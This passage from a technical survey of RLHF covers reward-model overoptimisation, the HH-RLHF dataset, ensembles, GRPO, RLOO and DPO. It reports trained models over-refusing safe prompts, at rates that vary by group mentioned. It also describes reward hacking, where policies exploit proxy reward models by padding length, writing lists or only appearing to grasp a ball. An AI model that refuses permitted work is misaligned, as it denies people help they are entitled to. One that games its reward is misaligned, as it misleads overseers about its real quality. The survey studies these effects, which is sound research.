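Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change to the starting policy. That policy has not been optimised for the reward, so a small change in the right direction raises the average reward in proportion to its size. The KL divergence starts at zero, its minimum, so it grows with the square of the change. Doubling the change therefore doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence. The researchers inferred that the policy stayed within this small-change range for most of training.

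The formula for the optimal policy gives the same relation without requiring small changes. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The optimal policy then raises the average reward by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), which gives

gain in reward = s × √(2 × KL divergence).

With s = 1, the gain is 2 at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats. Under this assumption the formula holds at any distance, so a straight line does not by itself show that the policy has changed only slightly. Bai and colleagues speculated that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given divergence. For normally distributed rewards, an upper limit of this form exists, because no policy can do better than the optimum at the same divergence.

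When policies of different sizes were trained against the same reward model, plotting reward against the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy gave roughly parallel lines. If this held generally, developers could predict a large policy's reward from its starting score and a training run with a small policy, which takes less compute. Later researchers also used the square root of the divergence to measure distance when they fitted formulas to overoptimisation.

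Comparisons between these runs and best-of-n sampling depend on which formula a paper uses for the KL divergence of best-of-n. Bai and colleagues put the best of 64 responses at log 64, or 4.2 nats, about 1 nat more than the usual formula gives.

### The public dataset

Anthropic released the comparisons, now usually called HH-RLHF, as pairs of conversations marked "chosen" and "rejected". The files don't record how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen reply. The harmlessness pairs all come from the starting model, so in many of them both replies are poor.

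Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the chosen harmlessness conversations. In only 11.8% did the assistant refuse for safety reasons or explain the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant failed, for instance by misunderstanding the request, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of the dataset that leaves out 903 of the 2,307 pairs in one harmlessness subset because its creators judged them toxic.

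*Negating Negatives* (2024) estimates that only 8% of chosen responses in the whole dataset are toxic. The estimate by Chehbouni and colleagues covers only harmlessness pairs, which make up about a quarter of the dataset, so it would correspond to roughly 12% of all pairs. The remaining difference could easily come from using a toxicity classifier instead of human readers.

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older models on the data with direct preference optimisation. The models refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. Models trained only on the helpfulness pairs refused almost nothing. The excessive refusals that Anthropic saw in its own policies also appeared in these much smaller models, which were trained by another method. Refusal rates on safe prompts also varied with the group mentioned. A GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned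 African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older".

Some labels are wrong. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for comparisons that conflicted with others on similar prompts. They measured how much an example from a similar comparison changed the probability that a 9-billion-parameter model gave to the labeller's choice, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the most unusual cases. Gemini confirmed errors 2.2 times as often in these cases as in randomly selected ones. On the confirmed errors in the test set, trained models disagreed with the human label 73% to 83% of the time, which the benchmark counts as mistakes. Because language models also identified the errors, their agreement with the trained models could partly reflect shared biases.

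Correcting or removing the flagged training comparisons raised overall accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, so the errors this method finds explain little of the reward models' limited accuracy. Pairs of similar responses probably matter more. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that HH-RLHF contains many more such pairs than other preference datasets, and that reward models trained on it become uncertain sooner when researchers deliberately reverse some labels.

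The dataset nevertheless became a common test of training algorithms. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers citing Anthropic's work and found that fewer than half were about safety. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still calls the dataset a standard benchmark. That study excludes samples longer than 512 tokens and trains on 70,781 samples, about half from the harmlessness data. The full release has 160,800 training pairs, and about a quarter concern harmlessness. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness affects how often a policy refuses, so results on "HH-RLHF" are comparable only if the studies used the same subset.

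## Measuring overoptimisation with a simulated labeller

Every point on the 2020 overoptimisation curve for Reddit summaries needed fresh human comparisons, so the curve covers one reward model and a few policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a large reward model, so they could repeat the measurement for many smaller reward models without collecting new human comparisons. They found that quality rises and then falls along a predictable curve as optimisation continues. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the quality that policies could reach.

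### The gold model and its proxies

The simulated labeller, called the gold reward model, was the 6B reward model from InstructGPT. A 1.2B supervised model wrote pairs of responses to instructions, and the response with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and set aside 10% for validation. They then used these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

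The researchers optimised policies against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score is what a developer would see during training, while the gold score stands in for people's judgement of the responses. To make the scores comparable, the researchers shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

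### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score R closely followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The researchers fit the constants α and β separately for each method. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation erodes it. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which they set to zero in these runs.

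They chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the highest score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a score of βd.

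The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling and α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.91 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 106 | 10.3 | out of reach | 1.55 (peak) |
| 400 | 20 | out of reach | 1.01 |

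Reaching the best-of-n peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and reaching 16 nats would take 24 million. The reinforcement learning peak is sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.15 to 0.14 moves the peak from 106 to 171 nats and raises its height from 1.55 to 1.83, so a small error in the fit can give a stopping point for training that is far off.

With the constants in the example, as in the real results, PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy, while each PPO update builds on the last. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

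The second formula also describes methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### Model size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxies' parameter count grew. This let the researchers predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

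Policy size mattered less, although the researchers tested only two sizes. The 6B policy started from better responses and gained less from optimisation than the 1.2B policy. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

With a larger KL penalty, the policy earned a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. In these runs the penalty worked like early stopping, because it held the policy at a smaller divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. The two failed 1B runs on Reddit summaries also showed that a penalty doesn't guarantee an early stop.

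### How many comparisons a policy can use

More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons did not help. With 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, against 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues note that the threshold of 2,000 conflicts with some of OpenAI's other internal results.

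They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and contains no information about any others. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain from M comparisons cannot exceed about

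σ × √(2 log(2M)).

A KL divergence of K nats separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the lower of the two limits applies. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so this result does not establish the exact formula. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the two larger proxies. The researchers used only simulated labels and did not train any policies.

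### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

A regressional effect occurs when the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly means choosing lucky noise. If the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the expected gold score at a proxy score of p is

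p × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

With equal variances, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but the expected gold score still rises as the proxy score rises, so this effect alone cannot explain the fall in gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to an extremal effect, in which optimisation produces responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. On this reading, β measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar text, and larger proxies have a smaller β because they are more robust.

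A causal effect arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In these experiments, a causal effect would look much like a regressional one. In an adversarial effect, the policy manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, but warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

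Noise alone can also make quality collapse if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 draws, where each score was the true quality plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, quality kept rising. When both quality and errors had heavy tails, with extreme values much more common, quality could fall back towards zero. The paper argues that a KL penalty does not solve this problem. The fall in the gold score therefore does not prove that the proxies failed on unfamiliar text, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a different noise distribution could also explain it.

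### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model always picks the same response from a pair, even if the scores differ by only 0.01. To imitate human disagreement, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used openly available models, with a 7B gold model, and got curves similar to those of Gao and colleagues. But random mistakes are easier to average out than shared ones. The labellers who rewarded copied summaries in 2019 appear to have erred in the same direction, so collecting more data from them would not have corrected the error.

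As in Anthropic's split-half test, the gold model and the proxies may share undetected weaknesses, because Gao and colleagues built them all from GPT-3-style models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this problem. The researchers judged the same policies with a large T5 model trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, and with PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons. They found more overoptimisation when PaLM 2 was the judge.

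Using a stronger judge does not remove the difficulty. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that random error in the judge cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the models it is checking. Using two judges with independent errors can separate these kinds of error, and Afrin and Shihab recommend judges of different kinds, such as a language model and a program that checks answers exactly.

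In one example from Gao and colleagues, the gold model's own choice is doubtful. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters.

| Number of responses sampled | Subject of the selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
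| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. So by the experiment's measure, the answer selected from 30,000 responses was better than the one selected from 10.

A similar doubt applies to a more recent study of creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32B gold judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. This judge's rating of one policy peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. That accuracy was measured on stories written by people, and the judge may be less reliable on stories from a heavily optimised policy. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

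Gao and colleagues think the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. Human labellers can choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. In an earlier experiment, for example, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from them. The human-judged curve from 2020 also rose and fell, which suggests that the general shape carries over to people, but α, β and the divergence at which quality peaks may differ.

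### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data and the output layer's starting weights. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

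Suppose four models score a response at 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it at 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0, since the variance is 4. If all five models score another response at 1.8, the first response ranks higher by the mean, but the second ranks higher by either of the other two measures.

With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% (70% in the abstract) with 25% of labels reversed. With the noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not. The ensembles' responses beat a single model's on only about 58% of prompts, so the percentages overstate the benefit on a typical prompt.

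With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty with weight 0.01 eliminated it with no clear loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

The KL divergences (in nats) for PPO are hard to compare with those of Gao and colleagues, because Coste and colleagues estimated theirs by averaging half the square of log(π/ρ). This estimate can't be negative, but it is accurate only when the policy is close to the reference model. For instance, a sample with a log(π/ρ) of 10 contributes 50 to the average.

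Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human comparisons, including the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. They pretrained five T5 models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not. The table shows how often the larger T5 judge scored a Reddit summary selected using 3-billion-parameter reward models above the supervised model's summary.

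| Reward used for best-of-n sampling | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

Different pretraining seeds helped because they made the models' mistakes more varied, but all the models still shared some mistakes. In Anthropic's data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After PPO against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and overlapped more with the posts. When the researchers trained a summariser for factual accuracy, it learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

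The variance of an average explains why more models can't fix this. If J reward models each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between their errors is c, their mean has an error variance of

σ² × (1/J + c × (J − 1)/J).

For five models, this is 0.2σ² if the errors are independent and 0.6σ² if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab point out that disagreement between the models can't reveal the shared part of the error, because that part changes all their scores equally. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that a growing ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

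A reward's zero point is arbitrary, so the scores from two equally good reward models can differ by a constant on a given prompt. This makes it meaningless to take the lowest or median score across models. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small multiple of (r(preferred) + r(rejected))² to the loss, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero.

Every member of an ensemble takes up memory during PPO. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single 1.3B reward model three output layers and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models. But all three outputs share the same underlying network, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such models tend to share errors.

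### Fresh comparisons and unusual responses

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Anthropic did each week. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With the constants from the earlier example, four rounds would raise the peak of 1.55 to about 3.7.

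In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7B gold model. Quality improved in each round, but the gains levelled off after about three, and some overoptimisation remained. The gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats in the first round but stayed positive in the final one. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best.

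The most reliable policies restarted from the supervised model in every round, whereas Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the last policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, policies that had overoptimised early did not recover, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A new reward model could correct the old one's mistakes, but further training did not reliably undo what the policy had already learned.

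Ensembles are least informative on responses far from the training data, where all the members can make the same mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures how unfamiliar a response is by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error marks a response as unusual, and best-of-n sampling then subtracts a penalty for unusual responses from the reward. In the paper's tests, quality kept improving as n increased, whereas with ordinary best-of-n sampling it improved and then declined. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead leaves the reward unchanged and tunes how strongly to select for it. This method outperformed always taking the highest-scoring response.

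## Training without a value network or without a separate reward model

According to Lambert's *Lecture 4*, the weights of PPO's four language models take up about 56 gigabytes when each model has 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omit the value network. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, so it needs neither a value network nor a reward model. In experiments so far, dropping the value network has reduced performance only slightly. Dropping the reward model has usually reduced it more, largely because the policy no longer learns from judgements of its own current responses.

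### Other responses as the baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, treats a whole response as one action. For each sampled response y, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

(R − b) × gradient of log π(y),

where R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response, and b is a baseline. A response that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes less likely. A baseline that does not depend on y leaves the average update unchanged, but a good estimate of the expected reward makes each update less noisy. PPO's value network supplies such an estimate at every token.

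The running average of all rewards takes less compute as a baseline, but it does not depend on the prompt. This is a drawback with a learned reward, because comparisons allow the reward's zero point to differ between prompts. RLOO therefore samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one, so any constant added to all the rewards for that prompt cancels.

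DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score, which includes the response itself, from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in the response, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose the reward model scores four responses to a prompt at 3, 1, 0 and 0. Leaving out the KL penalty, the advantages are:

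| Response | Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| D | 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −0.82 |

Within one prompt, the RLOO and GRPO advantages differ only in scale, but that scale affects how much each prompt influences training. If the scores were 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, the RLOO advantages would be 100 times smaller, while the GRPO advantages would stay almost the same. GRPO would therefore give this prompt almost as much weight as one with clear differences, even though a gap of 0.03 means, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response only 50.7% of the time.

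Lambert's formula for GRPO and his example code define the standard deviation differently, as also happened in the rewrite of the 2019 code. The formula divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, but the PyTorch function in the code divides it by one less. With four responses, the code's advantages are 13% smaller than the formula's.

The two methods also apply the KL penalty differently. RLOO subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages, as PPO does. GRPO usually computes advantages from the raw scores and adds the penalty to the loss separately. Because GRPO rescales the scores but not the penalty, the same β has a different effect in each method.

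### Testing the value network on summaries and dialogue

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that PPO guards against noise that fine-tuning a pretrained model rarely produces. Such a model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. Lowering λ makes the advantages depend more on the value network's predictions, and in their PPO runs the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm.

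They then compared complete methods on the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. They used 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models for both, and also a 7-billion-parameter Llama for dialogue. GPT-4 compared each policy's output with the human-written summary or the dataset's preferred reply.

| Win rate | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
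| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 4 responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a value network, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Comparing the fourth and fifth rows gives the most direct test of the value network. Replacing it with a running average did not lower the win rate in any of the three settings. RLOO improved on both methods but requires generating more responses per prompt. It also makes better use of those responses than fine-tuning on only the best one, which discards the other responses' scores. When the researchers added noise to the scores, reward fell much less with RLOO than with fine-tuning on the best response.

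The comparison with PPO is weaker evidence. In the Llama dialogue runs, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. Such short replies suggest this PPO run went wrong, so its 32-point deficit probably overstates the harm from using a value network. The researchers did not use human judges or study overoptimisation.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

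DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, q(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(q(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, which is all that the pairwise loss uses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, substituted the difference into the loss and replaced q with the policy π that they wanted to train:

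loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / ρ(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / ρ(rejected))).

The quantity β log(π/ρ), called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. In the earlier example of an optimal policy at β = 0.5, two responses with rewards of 0 and 1 went from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.549 and 0.451. Their implicit rewards are 0.5 × log(0.549/0.9) = −0.247 and 0.5 × log(0.451/0.1) = 0.753, which differ by 1, just as the true rewards do.

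Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to

β × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of preferred),

so the policy changes most on comparisons that it currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the rejected response by 12 nats and that of the preferred response by 2. The gap is 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1, so the loss is 0.313, the same as if the preferred response had gained 10 nats and the rejected one had not changed. But the preferred response is now 7.4 times less likely than before. When Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the Reddit comparisons, the implicit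 rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries generally fell.

The lost probability goes to other responses, which labellers may never have judged. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second has zero probability, so a policy that produces the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% has the same loss as one that always produces the first. The KL-penalised objective rules out the third response because the reference model gives it zero probability.

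In an experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in no comparison from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for PPO also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are not optimal for PPO. So although DPO is derived from PPO's objective, the two methods are not equivalent when the comparisons cover only some of the possible responses.

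### The first comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence they measured, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also had a higher win rate on news articles (36% versus 26%), even though PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts that had no comparisons.

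The dialogue experiment had no adequate PPO baseline. A publicly available PPO model did no better than the 2.8-billion-parameter base model, so the researchers used the best of 128 responses as a rough substitute. DPO matched or beat this substitute while generating one response per prompt. These results showed that DPO could work with little tuning, but not how it compared with well-tuned PPO.

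### Implicit rewards and validation accuracy

A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, since comparing the implicit rewards of two responses predicts which one a labeller will prefer. In their 2024 reproduction of the Reddit results, Huang and colleagues found these predictions less accurate than those of ordinary reward models at all three model sizes, across four seeds. They trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons, with the same learning rate and batch size, and set DPO's β to 0.05, as in their PPO runs.

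The researchers suspected three causes. The reward model's loss applies only at the EOS token, while DPO's applies to every token in the response. DPO's loss also contains β, which the reward model's loss lacks. Finally, a reward model can change a score substantially by adjusting its output layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens for the same effect. They did not test these explanations separately. Using the same learning rate for both makes the runs easy to compare, but that rate may suit one loss better than the other.

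*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result on responses generated by the models themselves. Separately trained preference models classified these responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and their predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones. This matters most when a policy's responses have moved away from those in the original comparisons and training requires judgements of new text.

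### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

Ivison, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. For each dataset, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model was trained on the same comparisons. The table gives average scores over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

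| Comparisons from | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (labels from a model) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (labels from a model) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets used to compare them, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of comparison data mattered more, as DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Relative to DPO, PPO's largest gain was 2.9 points in coding, while it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the difference in safety was less than a point.

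Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO and PPO on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They write that DPO did better, but their table lists scores of 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size.

Xu and colleagues found larger differences. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. On a safety dataset, DPO's results depended heavily on how well its starting model matched the comparisons. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe replies 55.4% of the time, against 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe replies from the dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing comparisons in which both replies were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, raised it to 95.8%.

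The researchers also tried DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote new replies, a reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. After four rounds, 99.9% of replies were safe, but they were still less helpful than PPO's. This version recovers much of the lost performance by using a separate reward model, which standard DPO omits.

For programming problems, the reward came from running the code against tests. PPO solved 22.4% of one set of competition problems, and the supervised model solved 15.2%. DPO solved none because its output had become meaningless code. These results show that DPO can fail badly, but they don't show how well it learns from human comparisons.

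PPO's settings also mattered. With a batch size of 64, PPO cut the success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, where a separate reward model scored the responses, the same changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Poor tuning of PPO can therefore reverse the result of a comparison with another method on some tasks but hardly affect it on others.

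### The value of fresh responses

PPO and ordinary DPO differ both in their loss and in which model's responses they learn from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated these two differences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 user prompts and used the same reward model throughout. For DPO, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Offline DPO took all its responses from the starting model, while online DPO generated new ones after every update. An intermediate version replaced the generating model with the latest one every 10 updates. The last column comes from separate runs on maths problems, where a program checked the answers.

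| Training method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both test instruction following. Offline DPO scored lowest of the trained models on every test. Whether online DPO or GRPO scored higher depended on the judge, so neither loss was clearly better. On maths, refreshing the generator every 100 updates was enough to score 58.9. Fresh responses therefore account for most of the advantage over offline DPO, and they don't have to come from the latest policy.

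Offline DPO needs the least compute, since it generates no text during training and trains only one model, with a frozen reference model beside it. For a team with a good fixed dataset and a modest budget, an average deficit of 0.7 points may be acceptable. *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes a research agent, chose DPO to avoid expensive online interaction and trained on about 21,000 pairs built from scored attempts. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes some of DPO's weaknesses to its particular loss function, so a better offline method might narrow the gap.

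Online DPO loses most of these savings because it needs a reward model or another source of labels and has to generate responses, although it still avoids the value network. In return, the policy is trained on judgements of its current mistakes, and developers can use prompts for which nobody has collected comparisons. Online training also brings back the risk of overoptimisation, because it depends on the reward model judging those responses correctly.

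### Averaging the loss by response or by token

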